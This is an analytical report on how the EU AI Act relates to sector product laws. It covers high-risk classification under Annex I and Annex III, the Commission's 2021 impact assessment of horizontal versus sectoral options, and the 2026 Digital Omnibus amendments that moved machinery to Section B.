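# Horizontal and sectoral regulation of AI in the European Union, and the role of common European data spaces

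## How EU product law works and where the AI Act fits

The European Union (EU) regulates artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act covers AI in every sector of the economy and applies in addition to older EU laws for particular products and industries, so a medical scanner or a lift that contains AI can fall under both. How to divide regulation between the Act and the older laws is still disputed. An amendment of July 2026 moved the regulation of AI in machinery largely back to machinery law, and whether to do the same for medical devices was still undecided in December 2026.

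Horizontal rules apply to a technology or an activity in every sector. For example, the EU's general data protection law applies to both a hospital and a corner shop with a loyalty card. Sectoral rules cover one industry or one type of product. The EU's toy safety law, for instance, applies to a company that makes dolls but not to a bank.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws of both kinds. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopt them. A regulation applies directly in all member states, whereas each state must first write a directive into its own law.

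### The common method for product safety

Many EU laws on consumer and industrial products follow a 2008 template called the New Legislative Framework. The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI follow it too, so they use many of the same terms as EU laws on products such as boilers and lifts.

The template begins with essential requirements, which state the result a product must achieve but not how to engineer it. For example, Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify a figure. The quotation is from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke that includes the 2026 changes.

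Harmonised standards, which European standardisation bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the technical detail. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, products that follow it have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume they meet the requirements the standard covers. Using the standard is voluntary, but a manufacturer that doesn't use it must show in another way that its product complies.

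This step is far behind schedule for AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended deadline of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The AI Act also lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption.

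A product must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it can be sold. The maker may assess some products itself, but others require a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated. Under the AI Act, a notified body's certificate for AI in a regulated product lasts at most five years, and the body can suspend or withdraw it earlier if the system no longer complies.

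The maker then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking responsibility for the product's compliance, and affixes the CE marking. The marking is the maker's own statement, though buyers often mistake it for official approval. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the marking.

After that, national public bodies called market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can order corrections or a withdrawal. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk AI system breaks the Act must also immediately correct it, disable it or take it off the market.

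### What the AI Act contains

The Act refers throughout to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work.

The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, divides AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The 2026 amendment added the ninth, a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. Most of the Act's obligations concern the second level, high-risk systems. The third level consists of systems with transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and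 anyone who publishes a deepfake professionally must disclose it. The great majority of AI systems fall into the fourth level and face almost no rules under the Act.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter in the AI Act. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities. Its provider must also evaluate the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

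The sector disputes concern the high-risk tier. Its core is a set of seven articles, each with one requirement:

- Article 9: the provider must run a risk management process over the system's whole life, covering risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.
- Article 10: the data for training, validating and testing the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.
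- Article 11: the provider must write technical documentation before sale, and keep it up to date, so that an authority can judge whether the system complies.
- Article 12: the system must record events automatically in logs.
- Article 13: the system must come with instructions that let a deployer interpret its output and know its limits.
- Article 14: people must be able to oversee the system while it runs, override its output and stop it.
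- Article 15: the system must be accurate, robust and secure to a degree that suits its purpose, which includes resistance to attacks such as tampering with the training data.

Around these articles stand further duties for the provider, of which the largest is a documented quality management system under Article 17.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires data that represent the people and the setting in which a system will work. This is hard to satisfy for a developer who holds data from only one hospital or one power grid. Such a developer might want a common European data space, an arrangement of rules, bodies and technical services through which organisations in one sector share data across the EU. Wider data could also help under Article 42, because a system trained and tested on data that reflect its setting is presumed to comply with the part of Article 10 about the setting.

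### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the Act determines which AI systems must meet these requirements. A system can be covered because of the product it is or belongs to (Annex I) or because of what it is used for (Annex III).

On the product route, a system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That law must also require a third-party conformity assessment of the product.

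A safety component is a part that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the first part of that definition to cover only functions that the provider intends to prevent or reduce such risks. AI used solely for convenience, performance or quality control unrelated to safety is therefore excluded. Under the same amendment, however, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component whatever its provider calls it.

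Article 6(5) gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples. The Commission released its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) for comment in May. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, by datalawgy, reports that the draft's examples of safety components include systems that detect collisions in machinery and systems that monitor gas concentrations where explosions are possible. A system that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component.

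The condition about third-party assessment seems to identify a class of product without fixing the procedure a maker must follow. Some sector laws let a maker assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards throughout, and the Digital Omnibus on AI confirms that this option remains available when the product contains high-risk AI. However, the maker may use the option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements. As long as most of those standards do not exist, the option is of little use.

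Under Article 6(2), an AI system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, even if no regulated product is involved. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The listed uses include sorting job applications, credit scoring, and serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

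A provider can avoid the high-risk classification for a system listed in Annex III if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the system, and systems that profile individuals cannot be exempted. Outside biometrics, providers of high-risk Annex III systems also carry out the conformity assessment themselves, without a notified body. Much of this route therefore relies on the provider's own assessment, with market surveillance as the main outside check. If a system falls under both Annex III and a product law in Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the product law's assessment procedure.

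Annex III is also easier to change than Annex I. The Commission can add or remove uses in Annex III by delegated act, a binding rule it adopts under powers the law gives it. It has no such power over Annex I. To move a product law from one part of that annex to another, Parliament and the Council have to amend the Act, as they did for machinery.

### Section A and Section B of Annex I

Annex I lists product laws in two sections, and which section a law is in makes a large difference to manufacturers. Section A holds laws that follow the New Legislative Framework, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. Section B originally covered cars, tractors, ships' equipment, railways and civil aviation, which have other approval systems. The sections no longer divide strictly this way, because machinery law follows the New Legislative Framework but has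 been in Section B since July 2026.

The manufacturer of a product covered by Section A must comply with both its product law and the AI Act's high-risk requirements. To keep this to one procedure, the Act makes the AI requirements part of the assessment that the product law already prescribes, with one technical file and one declaration of conformity. The manufacturer may also build the AI checks into its existing risk and quality management. The sector's notified bodies may assess the AI too, if earlier checks have confirmed that they meet certain conditions in the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

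Some duplication may also disappear. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts that specify where a Section A law already protects people at least as well as an AI Act requirement, so that the requirement can be reduced. The compliance burden under Section A will depend a good deal on those acts.

Articles 9 to 15 do not apply directly to a manufacturer in Section B. Only the classification rule in Article 6(1), an article on testing in real-world conditions, and the final provisions do, along with the articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) once the sector law has incorporated the high-risk requirements. The final provisions amend the sector laws so that, for example, the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components in cars. This is weaker than applying the Act directly, and the amendments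 for cars, trains and aircraft set no deadline for such rules. The legislators were stricter on machinery. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect those of the AI Act, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

Suppose a supplier sells a camera module that recognises a person in the path of a moving part and stops the movement. A lift maker builds it into lift doors, and another company builds it into an industrial press. The module is a safety component in both products because it exists to prevent injuries. If sector law also requires an outside assessment of both products, the module is high-risk in both under Article 6(1).

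Lifts are covered by Section A of Annex I. The lift maker, which sells the AI module as part of its own product and under its own name, must meet Articles 9 to 15. Among other things, it must show that the training images represent the people who will stand in the doorway, including children and wheelchair users. It needs information from the module's supplier to do this, and the Act requires the two to agree in writing on what the supplier will provide. A notified body then examines the AI along with the rest of the lift.

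The press falls under Section B, so its maker needs to follow only machinery law, which will include the AI requirements once the Commission has added them. If the Commission keeps those requirements close to the AI Act, the engineers will do much the same work for both products but have one fewer law to consult for the press. If the Commission departs from the Act, identical modules in the two products will have to meet different requirements.

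### When the high-risk rules apply

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, but the European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI because the standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament's October 2026 timeline listed the new dates unchanged, and they still stood in early December.

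A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. A company with a stable design could therefore sell an AI-equipped lift or medical device well into the 2030s without applying Articles 9 to 15 to it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

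## Why the Commission proposed one AI law in 2021

In early 2020 the European Commission planned to regulate AI partly by sector. In April 2021 it instead proposed the AI Act, one law for all sectors. It published its reasons, the alternatives it had rejected and the costs it expected.

### From risky sectors to risky uses

The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a consultation paper of February 2020, set out the first plan. An AI application would be high-risk only if both its sector and its particular use were risky. The future law would list every sector where significant risks were likely, and the Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. A use could be risky because, for instance, an error could injure someone or affect their legal rights. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the sector condition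 but normally not the use condition.

The Commission proposed exceptions in the same paper. Software for recruitment, or for other decisions that affect workers' rights, would be high-risk in every sector. Companies in every industry hire staff, so a list of risky sectors could not have captured recruitment software. Remote biometric identification, which picks out people in public places by their faces or other bodily features, would also be high-risk in every sector.

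At this stage the European Commission still expected to rely heavily on sector law. Where existing rules already covered an aspect of AI, as in medical devices and transport, they would continue to apply. The Commission thought the EU might also need a new law, because the existing ones had gaps. For instance, general product safety law did not apply to services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It also focused on dangers present when a product goes on sale, but updates and machine learning can change a product afterwards.

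Like the White Paper, the European Parliament's proposals of October 2020 would have treated an AI system as high-risk only if both its sector and its use were listed. Parliament's list of risky sectors was longer: employment, education, healthcare, transport, energy, the public sector, defence and security, finance, banking and insurance.

By then the Commission had changed its mind. In a footnote to its *Impact Assessment* (2021), published with the proposal, it replied that broad sectors were "not really helpful" for identifying risky uses. Some uses in a risky sector are harmless, such as document management in the courts, and some uses in a supposedly safe sector are dangerous.

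Only the second half of that reply is an argument against the two-part test. Document management would have failed the test's second condition anyway. But the law would not have covered a dangerous use in an unlisted sector unless legislators wrote another exception for it, as the Commission had already had to do for recruitment.

The European Commission drew up a list of AI uses, starting from 132 examples that international standards bodies had collected and adding others from Parliament and the public consultation. It judged them by ten criteria, including how severe and how reversible the harm would be, whether the people affected could opt out, and how far existing EU law already prevented the harm. The Commission left out algorithmic trading, which Parliament had wanted to include, because financial law already regulated it in detail.

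Sectors still played some role, since the Commission can add new uses to Annex III only within the annex's eight areas. For energy, the annex covers only safety components in supply, whereas Parliament had wanted to include energy production and distribution as a whole.

### The five options

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of impact assessments inside the Commission, gave the first version of the AI proposal's assessment a negative opinion in December 2020, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation Laying Down Harmonised Rules on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The Board accepted a revised version the following March in the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021).

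The revised version compared five options:

- Option 1 was a voluntary label for trustworthy AI. Providers could choose to apply for it, and would face penalties if they claimed it without meeting its requirements.
- Option 2 was the sectoral approach. The EU would revise existing laws or write new ones for particular uses of AI, case by case, and each law could have its own definition of AI, its own requirements and its own authorities.
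- Option 3 was a single horizontal law with binding requirements for high-risk systems and a few transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes.
- Option 3+ was the same law with voluntary codes of conduct for AI that is not high-risk.
- Option 4 was a horizontal law that applied the full requirements to every AI system, whatever its risk.

The European Commission compared each policy option with a baseline in which the EU passed no AI law. The first four rows of the table below list the objectives it used to measure effectiveness.

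| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 3+ | Option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and fundamental rights | no better | partly better | better | better | much better |
| Legal certainty | no better | partly better | better | better | better |
| Enforcement | no better | partly better | better | better | much better |
| Single market | partly better | partly better | better | much better | better |
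| Efficiency | cost-effective | cost-effective | cost-effective | cost-effective | not cost-effective |
| Coherence with EU policy | partial | partial | full | full | full |
| Proportionality | proportionate | proportionate | proportionate | proportionate | disproportionate |

Option 4 did at least as well as Option 3+ on three of the four objectives, but the Commission rejected it because it would have burdened a great deal of harmless software for little benefit. The Commission rejected Option 2, the sectoral approach, mainly because of its limited coverage. It rated both Option 2 and Option 3+ cost-effective and proportionate, so the choice between them depended on effectiveness and coherence. It marked Option 2 down on coherence for covering only some AI systems, which was also a main reason for the option's low marks on effectiveness.

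### The estimated cost per system

The cost figures come from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which consultants prepared. They worked out how many hours each requirement would take for an average AI system and multiplied the hours by a standard wage for the information and communication sector.

The European Commission estimated that, for a provider already following normal business practice, meeting the requirements would cost €10,780 per AI system: €2,763 for data, €4,390 for documentation and traceability, and €3,627 for information to users. It assumed that companies would do about a third of this work without any law, which left an added cost of €6,000 to €7,000 per system. That is about 4% of €170,000, which the Commission took as the average cost of developing an AI system.

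Some companies would pay more. A provider that had not properly tested its system for accuracy and robustness would spend another €10,733. If a notified body had to review the system's documents, that would cost between €3,000 and €7,500. The organisation using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight if the use required it.

To estimate the total cost for the EU, the Commission applied its percentages to a forecast of up to €65 billion of AI investment in 2025. Option 4, which covered all AI, would cost about €3 billion. The Commission guessed that between 5% and 15% of applications would be high-risk, so Option 3 would cost between €100 million and €500 million, plus roughly €100 million for outside assessments.

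These figures are rough and depend heavily on what the European Commission assumed companies already had. It reasoned that makers of regulated products and sellers of biometric identification would already have a quality management system, so it counted the cost of auditing one but not of setting one up. That is plausible for a manufacturer of medical scanners, but a start-up that sells recruitment software may well have to build one from nothing. Compliance for a single system would also take about a tenth of the annual value added of the average firm with fewer than ten employees, which was €69,000. The Commission acknowledged that its support measures, such as free testing facilities, would not fully offset these costs for small companies.

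The Commission gave no comparable figure for Option 2, the sectoral approach. The cost table has "n/a" in both columns because the Commission held that the costs would depend entirely on sector laws that had not yet been written. The list of high-risk uses was also unsettled when the Commission estimated the cost of Option 3, the horizontal law, so it assumed what share of systems the law would cover. It could have made a similar assumption for a group of sector laws. Because it did not, the impact assessment contains no evidence that a horizontal law is cheaper than sectoral ones.

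### The Commission's case against Option 2

Regulating AI sector by sector would have required changes to about nineteen product laws, by the European Commission's count. Thirteen of them, including those on machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, follow the New Legislative Framework. The other six cover aircraft, railways and various kinds of road and farm vehicle. Because so many laws would need revising, the Commission expected that the timetable would be unclear and the work might take very long, while public mistrust of AI grew. It also expected legislators to act on a particular use of AI only after concerns about it had emerged.

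Product laws would have been only part of the task, because many of the uses that worried the Commission involved no regulated product. No EU product law covers software that ranks job applicants or decides who receives a social benefit. Banks had guidelines from the European Banking Authority on automated credit scoring, but no sector-specific EU rules or guidance covered lenders outside the regulated financial sector. The Commission did not want to put AI requirements into data protection law, which is deliberately technology-neutral. Under Option 2, each of these uses would therefore have needed either a new law or an amendment to an existing sector law. The Commission cited a New York City Council proposal on automated hiring tools as a model of such a law.

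Existing law on discrimination and data protection applied to these uses, but it mostly bound the organisation using the software. An employer whose software unfairly rejects applicants breaks equality law, even if the employer could not have discovered the bias. The software's developer, who could have tested for bias, often had no duty to do so. The European Commission doubted that separate sector laws would divide obligations properly between developers and the organisations using their software.

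Its other arguments were about consistency. If each law had its own definition of AI, the same software could count as AI in one sector but not in another. One system might also fall under several laws with different requirements. A company that sold both remote biometric identification and tools for making deepfakes would have to certify them under separate procedures and could reuse little of the work.

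Finally, authorities in different sectors would have had no common forum and no procedure for joint investigations. For example, a medical device authority that found a flaw in a widely used image-recognition technique would have had no regular way to warn the authority responsible for lifts. Under Option 3, a European board would bring the national authorities together.

### What the Commission conceded

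The European Commission wrote that sector rules (Option 2) would probably limit risks in the sectors they covered "better than a horizontal framework", because the obligations could fit each use precisely. The AI Act sets general requirements and leaves it to standards and individual providers to fit them to each use.

It also expected the total cost of Option 2 to be low, because the EU would act only on specific problems and could often do so when routinely revising a law. Authorities that already supervised a sector would need only modest extra resources. Companies in such sectors were used to regulatory requirements, so new ones would hamper innovation less.

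The Commission thought Option 2 would deal well with medical AI because the health sector already had a well-developed regulatory system. It still saw an advantage in Option 3+, because developers of lower-risk medical software could use a voluntary code of conduct to show that their software was trustworthy. But a sector law could also have provided for such codes.

### How well the evidence supports the choice

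Much of the case for EU action rested on the fear that member states would pass conflicting laws, though few such laws existed. The European Commission listed a prototype data ethics seal in Denmark, a voluntary certification scheme in Malta, a code of ethics in preparation in Spain and recommendations for self-regulation in Finland. Belgium, Sweden, the Netherlands and Portugal were considering whether they needed binding rules. A German advisory body had recommended a horizontal system with five levels of risk, but Germany had not enacted it.

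It was reasonable to act before national laws conflicted, since companies find it hard to undo investments made under national rules. But the risk of fragmentation is a reason to legislate at EU level, and the sectoral laws in Option 2 would also have been EU laws. A directly applicable regulation on AI in lifts prevents conflicting national rules on the subject as effectively as a general AI regulation does. The risk of fragmentation therefore favours a horizontal law only for uses that no sectoral law would cover.

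The public consultation did not settle whether to regulate AI horizontally or by sector either. All the member states supported coordinated EU action, which either approach could provide. Among small and medium-sized companies, 40% saw a need for new legislation and 37% saw gaps in existing legislation, while 16% considered existing law sufficient. The Commission also admitted that its evidence of actual harm was limited. It had individual cases of discriminatory or faulty systems but no representative data by sector, so it could not show where sector law was failing most.

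A more serious weakness is that the European Commission assessed the sectoral approach only in its least organised form. Option 2, the sectoral option, was designed without a common definition of AI, shared requirements or a forum for authorities, and the Commission then counted their absence against it. The EU could have adopted a short horizontal law with a definition, a model set of requirements and a coordinating board, and left the requirements to be written into each regulated sector's own law. The Commission did not assess that combination, although its preferred option used something close to it for cars and aircraft, now in Section B of Annex I to the AI Act.

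The Commission's argument about delay was inconsistent. It objected to Option 2 because revising many sector laws could take a very long time. But in a footnote supporting Option 3, it wrote that the laws on products like cars "are regularly updated", so AI requirements could be expected in them in good time. If so, the same updates could have introduced AI requirements for cars under Option 2. The Act ultimately set no deadline for these sectors.

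The horizontal approach has also had delays. The European Commission assumed that a large set of harmonised standards could be available within three to four years, or by the spring of 2025. Most were still missing in October 2026, and their lateness was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. Nineteen separate revisions might have taken even longer, but the difference in speed is much less certain than the Commission suggested.

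The case for a horizontal law is therefore strong for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and similar uses, because there was often no suitable sector law to amend and developers had few duties. It is weaker for products that already had a detailed safety law and an experienced authority, where the Commission's own analysis partly supported the opposite choice. For these products, the main benefits of a horizontal law were consistency and shared expertise, but manufacturers would have to bear the cost of complying with a second set of rules, which later became their central complaint.

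### The British alternative

Critics who prefer incremental regulation think the EU committed itself too early. In *Risks, Innovation, and Adaptability in the UK's Incrementalism versus the European Union's Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Asress Gikay argues that the Act's fixed risk categories adapt poorly to new risks and can burden systems more than their danger justifies. He prefers the United Kingdom's approach, in which existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields and Parliament legislates where a need becomes clear, though he thinks it needs strengthening.

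The UK government set out that approach in its March 2023 white paper, *A Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation*. It gave regulators five principles to apply under their existing powers: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. The medicines regulator, for instance, would interpret them for medical software, and the data protection regulator for the use of personal data. The principles had no statutory force. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced a general AI bill by the end of 2025, and the sector regulators remained responsible for regulating AI.

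This approach resembles Option 2, but its principles are common to all sectors, which adds some of the coordination that Option 2 lacks. It also lets regulators start at once and correct mistakes without a new act of Parliament. The EU, by contrast, needed a full legislative procedure in 2026 to change the dates and scope of rules it had adopted two years earlier.

The approach would be hard to transfer to the EU. The United Kingdom can wait for evidence without much risk to its internal trade, because most of the relevant regulators and laws cover all or most of the country. If the EU waits, each of its 27 member states can legislate, and companies may face incompatible rules by the time the EU acts. Existing regulators also need legal powers over the conduct in question. If no authority has power over the developer of a recruitment tool, a set of principles does not create that power. Gikay's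 argument is more persuasive for sectors such as medicines and aviation, whose regulators can already demand evidence before a product is sold.

### Fundamental rights and product safety methods

Other critics accept that the EU needed a general law but object to the model it chose. The Commission applied the methods of product safety law, such as technical standards and conformity assessments, to systems whose main danger is discrimination or loss of privacy.

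In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed out that private standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, although they have little experience of fundamental rights and civil society has little influence in them. An engineer can test whether a boiler withstands a given pressure, but whether a hiring tool treats women fairly depends partly on which of several conflicting measures of fairness one adopts, which is a political and legal choice.

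Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit argue in *The EU AI Act* (2025) that product safety law aims to reduce risk to a level society tolerates, whereas courts protect fundamental rights by asking whether a particular interference with a particular person's rights is justified and proportionate. This cannot be certified before sale, because it depends on who uses the system and on whom. *The European Union's AI Act*, a law chapter written after the Act's adoption, also finds good reasons to be sceptical of the regulatory architecture.

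The original proposal gave almost no role to people affected by AI. The EU's data protection authorities criticised this in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021), and Edwards's *Regulating AI in Europe* (2022) counted it among the proposal's four main problems. People refused a loan by a faulty system could turn to data protection or equality law, but the proposal gave them no new right.

The European Commission had considered treating risks to rights differently from risks to safety. Under one variant, only systems with safety risks would have gone through a conformity assessment. For systems that threatened rights, providers would have supplied documentation and users would have managed the risks. The Commission rejected this variant because users already had to obey equality and data protection law, which often did not cover developers. That is a good reason to put duties on developers,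 and some problems, such as training data that leave out part of the population, are best corrected before sale.

It is less clear that the Commission chose the right way to check AI systems. It acknowledged that independent assessment would protect fundamental rights better than a provider's internal checks. Yet it proposed internal checks for nearly all the systems whose main risks were to those rights, partly because few people had the expertise to audit AI. It also decided against requiring a separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights, reasoning that data protection law already required something similar.

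Parliament and the Council changed some of this in the final Act. Public bodies and some companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using certain high-risk systems. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach, and people can demand an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. These additions meet part of the objection, but the Act keeps the standards and internal checks.

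The objection gives little support to Option 2, because the sector laws on toys, lifts and machinery use the same technique, and their notified bodies know even less about discrimination than a body set up to assess AI would. Critics who raise this objection want to improve the horizontal law by adding rights and outside scrutiny.

### General-purpose models

The strongest argument for a horizontal law today is that the same AI model can be used in many sectors, but this argument hardly featured in 2021. Although the Commission described AI as a general-purpose technology, its proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated systems according to their intended purpose, and the Commission expected providers to have each high-risk system certified for one or more specific purposes. A large language model has no specific purpose when its developer releases it. Other companies may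 build it into a tutoring program, a tool for summarising medical records or an assistant for factory technicians.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the proposal was still before Parliament and the Council. The two institutions then added rules for such technology during the negotiations, which *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2024) summarises. The Council included general-purpose AI in its position of December 2022, and Parliament proposed duties for the developers of the underlying models in June 2023.

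Option 2 probably could not have dealt with these models. An authority for medical devices, toys or machinery can examine a product that contains a language model, but it has no power over the model's developer if that company sells no products in its sector. If each authority demanded its own documentation of the same model, the developer would face repeated and possibly conflicting requests. A security weakness in the model would also affect all the products built on it at once, so it makes sense for one authority to investigate it.

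This argument justifies horizontal rules only for the model, and a sector regulator may still be the best judge of the finished product. A developer can document how it trained and tested a language model without knowing what dose of a drug is safe. But a company that uses the model to recommend doses has to show that the recommendations are safe, and a medical regulator knows better than a general AI authority what evidence to ask for.

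The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. This is much more centralised than the Commission's 2021 plan, which left enforcement to national authorities and expected their European board to need about ten full-time staff. In 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI extended the Office's role to some of the systems built on these models. The Office supervises a system if the same company develops both the system and its underlying model. It is also responsible for AI that forms part of the largest online platforms and search engines.

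If a model developer sells its own recruitment assistant, the AI Office oversees both the model and the assistant. AI in products covered by Annex I is an exception and stays with the national authorities. If the same model controls a safety function in a lift, the AI Office oversees the model, and a national market surveillance authority oversees the lift.

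## The 2026 dispute over returning regulated products to sector law

Manufacturers who objected to complying with two sets of rules asked the EU to abolish Section A of Annex I. Its twelve product laws would move to Section B, so makers of toys, lifts or medical devices would meet AI requirements through their own sector's law instead of the AI Act. The European Parliament voted for this in March 2026. The final law moved only the machinery law, but created a procedure for reducing overlaps in the other sectors.

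### From the Commission's proposal to the final law

DIGITALEUROPE, the trade association for Europe's digital industries, gives the fullest statement of the industry's case in its *Q&A* (2026), where it answers its opponents one by one. In March 2026 it had led a joint letter from 48 associations, whose members make products such as cars, farm equipment, medical devices, machinery and electronics.

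The campaign fitted a wider effort to cut regulation. EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution" in November 2024, and the Commission began proposing packages of amendments to existing laws in February 2025, according to the Council of the EU's press release on the adoption of the AI amendments, *Artificial Intelligence*.

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. The proposal left both sections of Annex I unchanged and mainly sought to delay the rules. For AI in regulated products, the high-risk rules would apply 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, and no later than 2 August 2028. The proposal would also simplify some procedures, for example by letting notified bodies submit a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a sector law. In December, the Commission proposed moving medical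 devices to Section B as part of a separate reform of medical device law.

The member states' governments were also much concerned with dates. The Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026) collects written comments from 21 of them on a February draft. Germany, Ireland and Estonia preferred fixed dates to the Commission's flexible start. Denmark wrote that a "targeted extension of deadlines should remain the main objective". Austria wanted to keep the original dates and delay only the penalties. France proposed a separate code for each of the twelve Section A laws, to show which products a notified body may assess. These codes would have had no use without Section A, so France was evidently still planning for it to stay.

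Some governments were more sympathetic to industry. According to DIGITALEUROPE, economy ministries in France, Italy, Spain, Sweden, Finland and Poland were open to the move or to something similar. Germany wanted sector rules to take precedence over the AI Act wherever the two overlapped. This account comes from a lobby group that was trying to persuade these governments, and the ministries' openness did not amount to a government position.

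On 26 March 2026, Parliament took up the industry's proposal and voted to delete Section A, move its laws to Section B and have the Commission add AI requirements to each of them through secondary legislation. Its amendments, in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), also removed the Commission's recitals on notified bodies for Section A products, which would no longer have been needed. Parliament also wanted AI to count as performing a safety function only if the product could not meet EU safety requirements without it.

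Negotiators for the two institutions reached a deal on the night of 6 May. Machinery would move to Section B, and the other eleven laws would stay in Section A with the new procedure for overlaps. The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. The morning after the deal, the association DIGITALEUROPE issued a statement, *AI omnibus* (2026), that called the machinery change a major win but complained that the negotiators had "dropped the ball" on medical devices and connected products.

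The European Union justified the machinery change in recital 42 of the new law by citing possible overlaps between the two laws, the specific nature of the sector and the need for simpler rules. Those reasons apply at least as well to medical devices, which the Commission had proposed to move. Moving only machinery therefore looks more like a bargain between Parliament and the Council than the result of comparing sectors.

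### The case against double regulation

Medical device law and the AI Act both require a company that sells an AI-equipped medical device to have a risk management system, a quality management system and a technical file. Article 43(3) of the AI Act combines the conformity assessments under the two laws. DIGITALEUROPE was therefore wrong to write that such a company must run two separate assessments, which "cannot be merged into one", and it contradicts that claim a few pages later in the same document.

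The association's argument about content is stronger, because a single procedure does not reduce the requirements themselves. If both laws require a risk assessment, the company and its notified body must check the product against both texts, even where they overlap. Until the 2026 amendment, the AI Act provided no way to set aside a requirement that a sector law already covered.

Sector law and the AI Act often differ in small ways that create extra work. Machinery law requires certain machines to record data on safety-related decisions, whereas the AI Act requires automatic logs of events throughout a system's life. An engineer can probably design one log that satisfies both, but someone has to confirm this first. Medical device law and the AI Act define terms such as "importer" and "putting into service" differently, and neither has a general clause establishing which law prevails.

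Software updates are a more practical problem because manufacturers issue them often. Under the AI Act, a provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee. Medical device law uses the term "significant change" instead, so the same update to a diagnostic program could require a new assessment under one law but not the other.

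Critics also see a conflict over how much risk a product may carry. Medical device law allows a risk if the clinical benefit outweighs it. If an opaque neural network finds tumours more reliably than a simpler program whose reasoning a doctor can follow, the manufacturer can argue that better detection justifies the opacity. The AI Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible and has no explicit test of benefit against risk.

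DIGITALEUROPE overstates the conflict when it concludes that a manufacturer cannot obey both laws at once. Article 9 of the AI Act also allows remaining risks if they are judged acceptable. However, it is unclear under the Act whether a benefit to patients counts in that judgement, and a manufacturer needs to know this before it designs the product.

The shortage of assessors is easier to measure. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intended to seek designation under the AI Act, according to figures from their association, Team-NB, cited by DIGITALEUROPE. A manufacturer whose usual notified body does not apply will have to switch or hire a second one. The count doesn't measure capacity, since the 20 may include the largest bodies. But the sector has little spare capacity. When the EU last replaced its medical device laws, certification times rose from 9–12 months to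 12–24, by DIGITALEUROPE's figures.

Missing standards make the shortage worse, because companies that could otherwise assess their own products then need a notified body. DIGITALEUROPE expected Section B to solve this by letting each sector's technical committee adapt the general AI standards to its own products, but those general standards were already late.

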